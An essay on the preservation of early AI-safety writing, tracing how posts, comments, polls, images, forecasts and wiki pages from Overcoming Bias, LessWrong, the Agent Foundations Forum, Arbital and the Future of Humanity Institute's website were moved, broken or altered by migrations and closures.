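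Yudkowsky left at about the same time. He founded LessWrong in early March 2009, according to an EA Forum entry, and the old addresses of his posts then redirected there. Midas Oracle took this for a "purge" and pointed out that four 2007 posts by the economist Justin Wolfers had stayed where they were. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had asked for his posts to be moved and that nobody else had asked. Without that reply, a historian with only the redirects could easily have made the same mistake.

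After the split, Yudkowsky's posts in the debate moved to LessWrong and the rest stayed on Overcoming Bias. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects 55 posts from the debate, followed by some later material. Hanson wrote 27 of them, Yudkowsky 25, Carl Shulman two and James Miller one. Someone reading the original 55 posts in order would have to switch sites 41 times, and a broken link at any switch could keep them from finding the next post. LessWrong's index to the exchange, also titled *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, recommends the book to most new readers.

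Traces of Yudkowsky's posts remained on the WordPress site. The August page of Overcoming Bias' *Monthly Archives* (2008) includes the opening of "Dreams of Friendliness", in which he begins to discuss a superintelligence that only answers questions. Hanson's short post about mislabelled sushi appears directly below it. The blog's readers saw this mixture at the time, but LessWrong's copies of Yudkowsky's essays don't reproduce it. One of Yudkowsky's posts on the page opens with a stray line of code, probably left over from copying the text between programs.

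The blog changed hands several more times without changing its addresses. According to Overcoming Bias, it was Hanson's personal blog for three years. In 2012 Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Shulman joined him so that Hanson could write a book, and in 2013 it became a personal blog again.

Hanson's blog moved to Substack in 2023, probably early in the year. One post from January 2023 uses the old address format. The blog catalogue ooh.directory recorded five posts that month, then none until June. Hanson usually wrote about three posts a week, so a problem with the catalogue's tracking of his feed is more likely than a four-month break from writing. The blog is still active, and its archive page lists posts up to 26 October (Hanson, 2026).

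When Hanson announced the move, he presented it as something he had put off for too long. Gwern replied in the comments that it was "a bad change" and that the blog had lost its tags, browsing by month and year, lists of posts by each author, and sidebar of recent comments. Gwern added that there were probably other losses, but nobody could check because the old site was gone. The author lists matter most for the history of AI safety because they were the easy way to find everything that one of the blog's few dozen contributors, such as Shulman, had written there.

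Other commenters thought the move worthwhile. They expected Substack's emails, app and recommendations to bring Hanson more readers, and pointed to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had reported more readers after a similar move. They may well have been right, but Gwern's main complaint was that Hanson had no need to take the old site down, since he could have published on both. Another economist, Kling, left his old blog online when he began publishing on Substack, and said in *The blog has moved* that he would return to it if problems arose.

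Hanson's own posts survived the move. *Foom Debate, Again*, his later reply to Yudkowsky, has its full text at an address in the new form. Because the domain is the same, Substack could forward most old links by removing the year and month, adding the letter p, and dropping the dot before "html". This would turn `2007/09/even-when-contr.html` into `p/even-when-contrhtml`, the form the imported posts have. It could fail where two posts from different months had the same ending. Overcoming Bias had an open thread every month, so there may be quite a few such cases. No published test shows how many of the old addresses still lead to the right post.

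The 2009 redirects for Yudkowsky's posts were set up on a server that the blog no longer uses, so they work today only if somebody recreated them after the move. If an old link to one of his essays gives an error, a reader can search for the title on LessWrong.

Links to individual comments are the most fragile. In the 2013 book, these links end in a # sign and a comment number. Browsers don't send the part after the # to the server, but use it to find a place on the page once it has loaded. An ordinary redirect therefore can't translate an old comment number into the new one Substack assigned, so at best the reader arrives at the top of the right post.

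The comment numbers in the book are above 518 million, far more than one blog could have received, which suggests that an outside service shared by many sites stored the comments. An export of the blog's posts might not have included them. After the move to Substack, a reader asked Hanson what had happened to the comments and mentioned wanting some from the AI debate. At least some comments are now back. A page at Overcoming Bias has comments that must date from 2008, since one commenter tries to guess what Hanson will post next.

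The recovery may be incomplete. A comment under *Foom Debate, Again* quotes a question about why nobody has seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from the rules alone, and answers "You haven't looked?" The question isn't in Hanson's post, so it presumably came from another commenter, whose remark doesn't appear beside the answer.

### Essays that outlive what they answer

Scott Alexander's reply to a lost Facebook post has the same problem on a larger scale. Alexander was arguing against the post, and he chose every quotation that survives from it. croissanthology compares the post's author, "Andrew Cord", to Celsus, an ancient critic of Christianity whose work is known only from a book written to refute it.

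The 2013 book of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was meant to prevent this kind of loss, and it does preserve the posts. It also prints comments by the debaters, some shortened, but each chapter refers readers to the original page for everyone else's. In the first chapter, Hanson imagines a company that plans to improve its own tools until it can "take over the world", and asks what would make such a plan believable. He opens the next chapter by saying that he "got lots of thoughtful answers", but the book includes only one of them, from Yudkowsky.

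In the third chapter, Yudkowsky asks how the case of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team did not take over the world, differs from the earlier cases in which a takeover succeeded. Hanson's printed reply is one sentence saying he had discussed the matter "here", with a link to a June 2008 post. The book gives the post's title and address in a note but doesn't reprint it there. If the link fails, a reader who can't find the post elsewhere won't be able to read Hanson's answer.

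The fourth chapter shows how a post copied without its comments can mislead. Hanson had listed factors that might let one competitor pull far ahead of the others, and had called an innovation with that effect "unfriendly". Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word to describe an AI's goals and final behaviour. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence, so his original wording survives only where Yudkowsky quoted it. Hanson also added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to the list without attributing them, so anyone who had only the post would credit them all to Hanson.

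## Forum and wiki moves at LessWrong and the Agent Foundations Forum

Moving a forum is harder than moving a blog, because a forum has many authors and most of them won't check whether their old posts survived the move. Between 2017 and 2020, LessWrong moved to new software, absorbed the Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller research forum, and imported its own old wiki. The people responsible meant to keep everything, and they seem to have kept nearly all the text. They mostly lost things stored outside it, such as poll results and diagrams. Old links now depend on redirects, and one set of redirects has already failed temporarily.

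### LessWrong's new software

Until 2018 LessWrong ran on code adapted from Reddit, and a firm called Trike looked after its servers. *Leaving beta*, a post from early 2018, explains that Trike had trouble applying security updates to the old code and wanted to stop maintaining the site. A small team had built a replacement, LessWrong 2.0. *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* invited the public to try it from 20 September 2017 at a temporary domain, lesserwrong.com, with a copy of the old database already loaded.

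The team let established users vote on whether the new site should take over LessWrong's domain. The likely alternative was a static archive, which would have kept the old essays online as fixed pages with little maintenance. One voter preferred the new software because an archive would leave authors unable to edit their old posts. Historians might have preferred the archive for the same reason, since its pages would not change. According to *LW Migration Announcement*, 376 users were eligible, and 102 voted to migrate and 15 to archive. The domain switched to the new servers on the evening of 22 March 2018, and the team then imported what users had posted since the first copy.

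*Leaving beta* promised that old links to LessWrong from other sites would keep working. In the comments, users urged the team not to break these links, and one suggested keeping a static copy of the old site and forwarding every old address to it. The new software gives every post a new address. A typical old path was `lw/deg/less_wrong_product_service_recommendations`, in which `deg` identifies the post. New paths begin with `posts` and contain a different, longer code, so the server needs some way to match each old code to a new one.

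To check that it had covered every kind of link, the team watched the old site's traffic data for the addresses visitors arrived at. This finds popular links quickly but misses any that nobody follows during the check. A reference in a paper, for example, may get one click every few years. If its address has the usual form, the general rule will probably still forward it. Unusual addresses that few people use are the most likely to break.

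On the old site, links to single comments ended with the comment's code, as in `lw/deg/less_wrong_product_service_recommendations/6yry`. Before the switch, a user tried that path on the new site and got a 404, which the team then fixed. The fix was possible because the code was part of the path. In 2018 the new LessWrong put comment codes after a # sign instead, as in old links to Overcoming Bias, so the server never received them and a later move would have been harder. Some more recent links put the code in a part of the address that the server does receive.

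The same user noticed that the new site returned code 200 for pages that didn't exist, so every missing page was a soft 404. A developer replied that the team hadn't yet looked into this.

The new site broke links to comments on deleted posts. On the old site, readers could open a link to such a comment and browse the replies, but the new site displayed comments only beneath their post. This affected a good deal of early material, because at least one major contributor, Roko, had deleted everything he had posted. Roko is known for "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. One user argued that the surviving comments were the best remedy for popular misconceptions about the episode, because they showed how contrived the idea had seemed to people who had read the original post.

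Someone else suggested leaving these links broken, since an author who deletes everything may want every trace removed. The same person then decided that the promise to voters mattered more. Someone pointed out in another reply that the old site already removed the author's name and text from a deleted post, and that much of a long thread's value is in other people's side discussions. A developer agreed to restore access to the comments, but no later report confirms that the team did.

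The switch also left behind six months of links to posts at the temporary domain. *Alert running final migration possible downtime* says that all of those links would redirect to the main domain, so LessWrong has to keep renewing both domains. At least one old-format address, for a thread of reader polls, still forwards to the thread's text.

### Missing polls and private backups

The polls in that thread have not survived. Users of the old LessWrong could put a poll in a comment by typing its options in a simple code. *Less Wrong Polls in Comments* explains that the software replaced the options with a tag such as `pollid:123` when the user posted the comment. The options and votes were presumably stored in another part of the database. The migration copied the comments with their tags, but the new site didn't turn the tags back into polls.

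In *Polling Thread Tutorial*, a user asked which parts of LessWrong and which related sites people read, including Slate Star Codex and Overcoming Bias. All eight questions are still there, but each now ends in a bare tag, numbered from 1047 to 1054, with no answer options or votes visible. If the software numbered polls in order, users had created more than a thousand by then. A few poll results survive because somebody copied them by hand. In one case, the author typed the percentages into the comment after a month, when 120 people had answered.

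A user noticed the missing polls before the vote and asked whether the team would keep the original database, in case other small things had gone missing. The team said it would store several copies on different machines. It didn't promise to publish them, because they contained private messages and email addresses. One developer thought a version without the private data wouldn't be hard to make, and another user wanted one for statistical research, but nobody set a date for releasing it.

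The poll results therefore probably still exist. If the copies are complete and the team still has them, someone with access could recover every vote, but no one else can see the results.

Old accounts did not move automatically. The new site encoded passwords differently, so the team didn't copy them and users had to reset theirs by email. Those who had never given an address could be locked out, and *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* advised them to add one before the beta ended. An author who can't log in can't repair dead links or replace missing pictures in their old posts.

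### Broken images

On 25 March 2018, three days after the switch, a reader reported in *Broken images in the sequences* that many images had stopped working in the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on reasoning. The reader found the essays on quantum mechanics, which depend on diagrams, almost unreadable. The team replied that it was still finishing the image import.

One of the missing diagrams had the path `static/imported/2008/04/10/fig4_2.gif`. That date is almost a year before LessWrong opened, so the diagram must have come from Overcoming Bias and had already moved once. A reader on the old LessWrong had also complained that pictures didn't appear in posts imported from Overcoming Bias. In one post, the first few pictures could still be opened from an outside server, but the last seemed to have been stored at Overcoming Bias and was no longer accessible.

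A separate site, ReadTheSequences, already had good copies of the diagrams. Someone had redrawn them all by hand in a vector format and offered them to LessWrong, along with a file containing the whole site. The new drawings are probably better for most readers, but anyone who needs to know exactly what readers saw in 2008 would have to look for an early snapshot. No one has published a count of the images still missing from LessWrong's old posts.

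Some images in LessWrong posts were never stored on LessWrong's servers. One frequent contributor writes posts in Google Docs, pastes them into WordPress and has them copied from there to LessWrong. When readers reported missing images, the contributor guessed that they had been on Google's servers all along. Images hosted elsewhere can stop loading at any time, even if nothing changes at LessWrong. Human Transit's photographs were lost this way when Typepad closed.

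### The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public in March 2015, after several months of private use. The forum was for technical work on alignment, mainly the problems in MIRI's research agenda. Early posts included one by Christiano on stable self-improvement as a research problem and several on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. The launch post on LessWrong, *New forum for MIRI research*, thanks three people for their work on the forum's code. Software that so few people have worked on is difficult to keep running once they move on.

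The LessWrong team built the forum's replacement, the AI Alignment Forum. EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry dates its trial version to 10 July 2018 and its official launch to 29 October. On launch day, lead developer Oliver Habryka wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the old forum would close within weeks. The team had worked with MIRI to import all the old forum's content and forward every old address to the right page on the new site, and had emailed contributors about the details.

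The announcement says that MIRI had maintained the old forum "for the past two years", but the forum had been open for about three and a half. A historian who relied on that sentence would look for the forum's beginnings in 2016 and could miss its first year and a half of posts.

The addresses of imported posts may also record when they were moved. An old post called "Exploiting EDT" (EDT is evidential decision theory) now has an address containing the code `5bd75cc58225bf0670374e7d`. This has the form of an identifier from MongoDB, the database software that LessWrong used before the change described in *Recent Database Migration*. The first eight characters of such an identifier give the time it was created, in seconds since the start of 1970. Here they come to 1,540,840,645 seconds, or the evening of 29 October 2018 in Greenwich. The new forum launched that day, so the code apparently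 dates the import rather than the writing of the post.

The forwarding later failed. Hebbar complained in *Vivek Hebbar's Shortform* that links to the old forum were broken, including those in many posts on decision theory. A LessWrong team member replied that a redirect had been in place for some time and had probably broken in the previous few months, and nobody on the team seems to have noticed until Hebbar mentioned it.

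Another reader traced the fault to the redirect. The old forum's address for "Exploiting EDT" ended in `item?id=32`. The redirect still sent visitors from the old domain to the Alignment Forum, but it kept the same ending, and the Alignment Forum had no page at that address. The redirect needed a second step to convert the number 32 into the post's new address. A visitor might easily have concluded that the team had never imported the post, although it was on the site all along.

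Old addresses of this kind are unusually hard to repair by hand because the ending `item?id=32`, unlike a typical WordPress address, contains no date or title to search for. The reader who diagnosed the fault identified the missing post and linked to a snapshot of it at archive.today, a smaller web archive. Later readers are much more likely to find a forum post if the citation gives its title as well as its address.

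According to an edit to the exchange, dated 14 October with no year shown, the old links work again, including links to comments. This is the latest public test of the forwarding. It still depends on someone renewing the old forum's domain, and it has to keep working through each change to LessWrong's systems. One such change, the switch to a new database, at first carried over only part of the record of which posts each user had read. *LessWrong is migrating hosting providers (report bugs!)* describes a later move to a new host and heavily revised code, and warns readers to expect new bugs.

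LessWrong's software can also change a correct link. In the same exchange, a commenter noticed that a link typed with the Alignment Forum's domain appeared on LessWrong with LessWrong's domain instead. Both addresses lead to the same post because the two sites share their content, but anyone using LessWrong's pages to count citations of the Alignment Forum would get too low a number.

### The old wiki

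LessWrong's first wiki had its own web address and ran on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. The 2018 move did not include the wiki, and one user asked at the time what would happen to it and suggested making a public copy. In September 2020 it still had about 2,000 page views a day. That month the team began moving the wiki's contents into LessWrong's new tagging system, in which users label posts by subject. Each tag also has a short article that anyone can edit.

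The team imported 573 pages, with about 266,000 words. Ruby (2020), in *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*, lists them by name under three headings:

| Treatment | Pages | What became of the article | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tag | 76 | It became the article for a new tag | Intelligence Explosion, Seed AI |
| Merged | 111 | Editors combined it with an existing tag's article | AI Takeoff, Orthogonality Thesis |
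| Wiki-only | 386 | It became an article that users can't attach to posts | AI Arms Race, History of AI Risk Thought |

The team's policy was to preserve anything of substance, even if it looked odd on the new site. It made two-thirds of the pages wiki-only because it thought they would make poor tags. Some covered minor ideas, some overlapped with other tags, and some, such as pages about people, weren't about concepts. This group included LessWrong's index to the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and its entry on Overcoming Bias. Ruby notes that editors have since deleted or merged some of the imported pages, so fewer than 573 may remain.

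Merging an old page into an existing tag was the most complicated treatment. The software first placed the old page's revision history, the record of every edit, before the tag's own history. Then a person had to combine the two articles, choosing the better passage where they conflicted. Until then, visitors saw only the tag's text, which might be a single sentence, and had to click "History" to see the old article.

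One reader thought the team had deliberately hidden the longer articles, and cited a discussion of manipulative technology on the page "Dark Arts" and a passage on "Groupthink" about treating online discussion as a community. A team member explained that nobody had merged those pages yet, and admitted that the page history made the omission look deliberate. At one point 75 pages were still unmerged. The team later announced that the import was complete, after dozens of hours of work by staff and volunteers.

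A merged page is a case of content drift for a reader following an old citation. A 2014 paper that cites the wiki's article on the orthogonality thesis (the idea that an AI could combine high intelligence with almost any goal) refers to a text that editors have since mixed with another. The old wording should still be in the page history, which most websites don't offer. But the combined history can mislead readers because it looks like the record of one article, when the wiki page and the tag were for a time separate articles by different people.

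The import also missed at least one page by accident. A reader looking through the old wiki found that "Adversarial process" had no counterpart on the new site, although the narrower "Adversarial collaboration" did. Ruby had gone through about 600 pages and recorded decisions in a spreadsheet, but the row for "Adversarial process" was blank. Ruby could see no reason for leaving the page out, apologised and offered to import it. Its title is not in the published list of imported pages, though the page may have been added later.

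The reader could find the gap only because the old wiki was still online. Readers of Overcoming Bias couldn't check for gaps this way after it moved to Substack. Keeping both versions online for a few months costs little and lets the people who know the material best look for mistakes.

About 30 pages were probably left behind, if Ruby's figure of 600 is roughly right. A team member described some of them as random or low in quality and doubted that LessWrong would import most of them, but said the team would keep them accessible. The team also planned to turn the old wiki off eventually, so those pages would need a static copy somewhere. Another reader asked whether the old wiki's addresses would redirect to the new pages, but the reply covered only the reader's other questions, about formatting. By the time LessWrong imported a second wiki, Arbital, it had a system built to hold wiki articles.

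### Forecasts stored somewhere else

In late 2020 LessWrong let authors put forecasting questions inside their posts. Readers could click on a scale from 1 to 99 percent to give an estimate and see what others had chosen. Ought, an organisation, ran Elicit, the service behind the feature. One post used the feature to collect forecasts about AI safety and when advanced AI would arrive. These forecasts would be useful evidence of what the community expected at the time.

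The posts were on LessWrong, but the questions were stored by Ought. An author created a question on Ought's website and pasted its address into the post, and LessWrong's software fetched the wording and the forecasts from Ought. Where the software doesn't do this, a reader sees the words "Elicit Prediction" and the address, and can't tell what the question was.

Ought also held information that LessWrong never displayed, so even a complete copy of LessWrong would not have contained it. If a reader changed an estimate from 20 to 60 percent, Ought kept both figures with their dates, while LessWrong showed only the latest. Ought's site also had the notes explaining forecasts and the record of how each question turned out.

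In December 2021 a reader found that Ought's page for creating questions was down. By December 2024 LessWrong readers could no longer send forecasts to Ought, and Habryka (2024), in *2025 Prediction Thread*, announced a replacement that LessWrong runs itself. Unless LessWrong had copied the old questions into its own system, those questions were at best a read-only record. The essays around them were unaffected.

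The replacement does not depend on another organisation, but it still keeps the forecasts separate from the text. A LessWrong developer, jimrandomh, explained in the comments that a post's code contains only the word "Prediction" and an identifier, and that other software has to fetch the rest from LessWrong's database. The old polls worked in much the same way. One question in the 2024 thread was whether any AI model would reach 75 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2025. Dozens of named users gave estimates, from 5 to 85 percent. If LessWrong changes its software again and copies only the posts, readers will see the word "Prediction" instead of those estimates.

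## Arbital's closure and its transfer to LessWrong

Arbital was a wiki for explaining AI alignment and mathematics. Its developers abandoned it in 2017, and the site stayed online in worsening condition until LessWrong imported its public pages in February 2025. Nearly all the text seems to have survived, but essays that Yudkowsky wrote largely alone are now articles that LessWrong users can edit and rank.

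### Why the project failed

Alexei Andreev, the programmer who started the site with Yudkowsky, gives its history in *Arbital postmortem* (2018). Yudkowsky pitched the idea in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into earlier attempts to organise knowledge online, found that nearly all of them were defunct, and said no. In January 2015, Andreev still had no better idea for a company and agreed.

Yudkowsky designed the site and Andreev wrote the code. They wanted to start with explanations, making the site a better Wikipedia. Each page would teach one concept, and the software would choose a sequence of pages to suit what the reader already knew. Debates, notifications, and ratings for pages and users would follow. Yudkowsky described the plan in a 55-page document.

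Arbital's main subject was AI safety, but the team doubted that a site about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would ever be widely used, so in 2016 the team concentrated on mathematics. People were enthusiastic about reading intuitive explanations, but very few would write them. At its busiest, Arbital had about a dozen regular writers and between 50 and 200 readers a day. Most of the readers were redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem.

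One person who had turned down an invitation to write for Arbital explained why in the comments. They said that answering a question on Math StackExchange brought quick thanks from someone with a specific confusion, whereas an Arbital page was written for no one in particular and might depend on other pages its author hadn't checked.

Andreev also thinks the site had too many features. For a long time Yudkowsky was its only serious user, so the team built things to suit him and often had to wait for his decisions. The company raised $300,000 in August 2016, but by then the team knew the project was going badly.

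The team next tried online debate, in which readers could attach probabilities to claims. LessWrong was in decline at the time, and *Arbital as single conversational locus* (alexei and Eric B, 2016) proposed Arbital as the community's new meeting place. The proposal is now a page on LessWrong, still dated 20 December 2016.

Early in 2017 Andreev burned out, and the other two members of the team left after a disagreement about what to do next. In *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), Andreev invited readers to use the existing site while a new blogging platform was under development. Several people replied that they had thought Arbital was closed to outsiders. One reader couldn't find a comment box, because by default visitors could only propose a comment for the page's owner to approve. Andreev worked on the new platform for the rest of the year, then abandoned it too.

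Andreev regrets not pushing to move the Agent Foundations Forum to Arbital. The move would have brought in users the team could easily reach, but it would also have put the forum's technical posts on a site that was about to lose its developers.

### The years of decline

In 2017 Andreev was "pretty certain that the platform is not going away", because Yudkowsky was still writing there and relied on its features. Andreev expected MIRI to adopt the site if the company failed, and arranged to transfer the software and intellectual property to MIRI while closing the company. The site stayed online, but it became very hard to use.

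In 2019, emmab described Arbital in *Arbital Scrape* as "unusably slow" and hard to search. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, published the same year, cites Yudkowsky's Arbital page on optimization daemons, so its first readers may have had trouble opening that reference.

Authors had no easy way to save their own work. Patrick Stevens, who had written a good deal for Arbital, had asked for a copy of the data about a year earlier and was told this was too difficult. Unlike Typepad's customers, Arbital's writers don't seem to have had an export file.

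emmab instead scraped the site and rebuilt it as plain web pages that work without Arbital's software. The first version lacked Yudkowsky's dialogue on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, and a reader reported the gap. The dialogue's old address ended in `solomonoff_induction/?l=1hh`. This suggests that it was a lens, Arbital's name for one of several texts on the same subject, and a program collecting only the main pages could easily have missed it. emmab, in *Arbital Scrape V2*, added missing pages, repaired links and formulas, and published the source code.

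On 28 June 2019, the reader who had reported the gap noted that the dialogue was also on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, so GreaterWrong's mirror of Arbital was probably built from emmab's second scrape. The mirror loaded quickly but had no controls for switching between lenses and no probabilities on claims.

According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), Arbital eventually stopped accepting new accounts and logins, and sometimes it didn't load. Authors could no longer correct mistakes. The mirror had become the practical way for most readers to read the site, and a member of LessWrong's staff called it a really good resource for linking.

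### The import of February 2025

The LessWrong team worked with MIRI to copy Arbital's public pages into LessWrong's wiki instead of trying to keep Arbital running. It announced the transfer on 20 February 2025. The pages included roughly 250,000 words by Yudkowsky, along with work by Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others.

The import didn't include private content. Arbital gave users private areas, and MIRI's staff were the first to get access to the site, so it may have held unpublished drafts or discussions of interest to historians. Nobody has announced what became of them.

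Copying only the text would have lost much of Arbital's structure, so the team also rebuilt some of the software. It introduced a new wiki page design a few weeks before adding the Arbital pages, partly to find bugs.

| Arbital feature | What it does | On LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lenses | Offer different texts on one subject, as tabs | Rebuilt |
| Summaries | Appear when a reader points at a link | Rebuilt |
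| Claims | Let readers give probabilities for a statement | Rebuilt |
| Red links | Mark concepts that nobody has explained yet | Rebuilt |
| Likes | Show publicly who approves of a page | Rebuilt in a similar form |
| Paths | Guide a reader through several pages | Read-only |
| Prerequisites | List what a reader should know first | Read-only |
| Page speeds and relationships | Indicate a page's pace and its links to broader or narrower topics | Read-only |

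The read-only features appear on imported pages in a limited form, but users can't add them to new pages. The features show which pages an author expected people to read first, but they don't fully reproduce what a reader would have seen in 2016, when the software was meant to adapt the sequence to each person.

For claims, the team revived LessWrong's own forecasting feature. According to the announcement, Ought had stored the older forecasts, and when it closed the connection, LessWrong imported all the existing questions and predictions and made them read-only.

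### The old addresses

The team planned to redirect arbital.com links to the matching LessWrong pages once Yudkowsky approved. It thought his approval might depend on further changes to the site, and hoped to finish within a few weeks. No later announcement has turned up to confirm that the redirects went live, so their start date and the current behavior of arbital.com are uncertain.

There are signs that the LessWrong team at least prepared to redirect old Arbital links. Arbital gave each page a short code as well as a name, and the AI Alignment Forum, which shares LessWrong's wiki, has an address for the corrigibility page that uses the page's Arbital code. LessWrong has also had a page on averting instrumental pressures at an address in Arbital's style, with a name followed by a code. A redirect that changed only the domain would produce an address like this, but so would an internal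 link copied over with the text, so the address doesn't prove that arbital.com forwards visitors.

Keeping the Arbital codes was sensible. The Agent Foundations Forum's redirect failed because it sent visitors to the new site with an old post number that was not valid there. If LessWrong can look up a page by its Arbital code, a redirect can use the code in an old link without converting it.

### The page on corrigibility

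A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting or deceiving them. Arbital's page on corrigibility was at `p/corrigibility`, and GreaterWrong's mirror uses the same path on another domain. The LessWrong address ends in `corrigibility-1`, presumably because another page already used `corrigibility`. A redirect based only on the name could therefore lead to the wrong page.

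The mirror of Arbital's *Corrigibility* page shows it roughly as it was in 2019. Links below the text lead to nine narrower topics, such as the shutdown problem, and to the broader topic of AI alignment. In one of the two reader comments that follow, the commenter disputes the page's description of utility indifference, a method for making an AI indifferent to whether people press its shutdown button. According to the page, the AI treats the probability of a button press as fixed. The commenter thinks it would be more accurate to say that the AI acts as if it were certain the button would do nothing.

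The disputed sentence is still in the article on LessWrong. A reader who sees only the article won't know that anyone objected. Comments on LessWrong's wiki pages are also less visible than they were on Arbital. One user who wanted to argue with an article found that clicking the comment button hid the article and opened a discussion about changes to the page. A staff member agreed that the wording should change, but thought comments on wiki pages should be less prominent than those on posts because more of them go out of date.

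LessWrong's version is better than the mirror for historical work in one respect, because the team imported old revisions as well as the final text. The revision history there shows that the article once used the term "Butlerian genie" for an AI that avoids modelling people's minds. An editor changed this to "mindblind genie" and later to "behaviorist genie". The mirror has only the last term, so someone searching it for the earlier ones could easily conclude that the page never used them.

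The import also displaced an article on corrigibility that LessWrong users had written. Ben Pace started it in July 2020 as a short article with almost the same opening definition as Arbital's. Other users expanded it in 2023, according to the edit history kept by the AI Alignment Forum (2020). The expanded version explained that people also use the word more broadly, for an AI that is generally helpful, and gave Christiano's definition.

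A later history, AI Alignment Forum's *Corrigibility*, includes a lens called "LW Wiki", which RobertM marked as deleted on 19 February 2025, the day before the announcement. The lens's version numbers continue from those of the 2020 article, so it appears to be the same text. The current article links to Christiano's 2018 post on corrigibility but doesn't include his broader definition, so a reader has to open the post to learn that he used the word differently.

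Users began editing LessWrong's imported *Corrigibility* page immediately. Tassilo Neubauer made three small changes on 20 February 2025, and Mateusz Bagiński made two more on 23 March, the larger of which added 119 characters. In August 2026, the page still listed no edits after Bagiński's.

By October 2026, someone had added a clause to the definition of "the hard problem of corrigibility" on Arbital's page. The page describes the problem as achieving total corrigibility everywhere through a single state of mind, in which the AI knows, for example, that it is still under construction. Under the new clause, "everywhere" includes the correction mechanism itself, and the AI must not manipulate the people correcting it and must remain correctable when it modifies itself. This may well be a fair clarification of the original idea, but anyone who quotes the current page as evidence of what Yudkowsky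 thought in the 2010s could attribute to him a clause that someone added in 2026.

The article now also serves as a tag, so dozens of LessWrong posts appear below it. Most are newer than the article, including Yudkowsky's "Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag" from 2022 and a 2026 post about corrigibility in the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. These posts make the page a good starting point for the later debate, but a less faithful record of how the article appeared on Arbital.

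### Editing, ranking and selection

The LessWrong team invited users to improve unfinished imported pages, but set a much higher bar for edits to the best ones, especially those in a single author's voice. The policy still allows substantive edits, such as the change to the definition of the hard problem.

Lenses offer another way to make large changes. In the comments on the announcement, a supporter of the system argued that the main difficulty for any wiki is deciding which edits to accept, because earlier authors often resist rewrites of their articles. On LessWrong, people can write a new lens and leave the old text alone. Readers' likes determine the order of the lenses, so a popular new lens could replace the original as the version people see first, though the original would remain available in another tab.

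Likes also determine which pages are easy to find. LessWrong orders its list of concepts by each page's highest-scoring lens. A page whose main text has 30 points but which has another lens with 50 appears above a page whose highest score is 40. Early on, much of the score came from Ben Pace and a colleague, who went through the list and liked the pages they wanted to promote.

A user complained that this buried heavily used tags such as "Rationality Quotes", which had 136 posts but no likes. The user suggested adding ten to both a page's likes and its number of posts, then multiplying the two sums. "Rationality Quotes" would then score 1,460 (10 × 146) and rank above a page with 50 likes and ten posts, which would score 1,200 (60 × 20). The colleague replied that having many posts didn't by itself make a page worth promoting, and that anyone who disagreed could like the page.

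The list therefore reflects what LessWrong's staff and users have valued since 2025. Arbital's *By Likes*, preserved on a second mirror, is a better source for what Arbital's own readers liked. "The rocket alignment problem", in which Yudkowsky imagines people talking about space travel the way they talk about AI, is near the top, as are several mathematics pages, including one on combining vectors.

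LessWrong's staff also compiled an ordered reading list of about twenty pages, relying on their own taste and feedback from paid test readers. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection. The list is useful to newcomers because Arbital's alignment pages had no fixed reading order, and the short introductions connect old terms to current ones. The introduction to "Context disaster", for instance, explains that people would now call the problem misgeneralization.

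But the list could mislead readers about what Arbital was. Only two of the 19 entries in its first part are about mathematics, both on Bayes' rule, although Arbital spent much of 2016 recruiting people to write about mathematics. The first part also omits "The rocket alignment problem".

These drawbacks are small for most readers. Before the import, they had to choose between the original site, which might not load, and a mirror that lacked some of its features. Now they can search the pages alongside the rest of LessWrong and correct mistakes again. Historians can use LessWrong for the revision history and check the wording against the mirror, which preserves the text as it was before LessWrong's users began editing it.

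Most replies to the announcement were enthusiastic, and one user was glad that the import would make "some important history" easier to reach. Another asked for a list of all the articles a given person had worked on. LessWrong's profile pages list individual edits, so fifty edits to one article fill that person's page. A staff member replied that no such list existed yet but that it was an obvious thing to want.

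## Institute and organisation websites that close or are rebuilt

An institute's website may hold the work of dozens of people, most of whom have no say in what happens to it, whereas a blog usually has one author, who can renew the domain or move the posts. The institute's reports, staff pages and event notices share one domain, so closing or rebuilding the site can break every citation to them at once. By then many of the authors have moved to other jobs, and whoever runs the site may not know which files other people cite.

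PDFs are especially easy to lose. Researchers often link directly to a report's PDF rather than the web page that introduces it. Someone rebuilding a site will probably redirect the pages in its menus, but can easily forget a folder of files that visitors reach only through outside links.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford, had its website at fhi.ox.ac.uk, a subdomain of the university's domain. FHI therefore didn't have to renew a separate domain registration, and no spammer could buy the address. But only Oxford could decide where the address pointed, and FHI couldn't keep it when the university closed the institute in April 2024.

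### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, and its staff wrote some of the first academic work on the risks of advanced AI. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a simple landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced FHI's website on 16 April 2024. The statement is now at futureofhumanityinstitute.org, a new domain outside Oxford's.

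The staff of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had several months to prepare for the closure. Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, writes in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The staff had been unable to update the website since 2022, so for about two years they couldn't correct a page or add a redirect.

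They could still make copies. Oxford's online repository, which keeps records and copies of its researchers' work, lists deposit dates for two of FHI's best-known reports: 7 March 2024 for *Whole brain emulation* (2008) and 8 March for *Reframing superintelligence*. It lists 12 April for the final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024).

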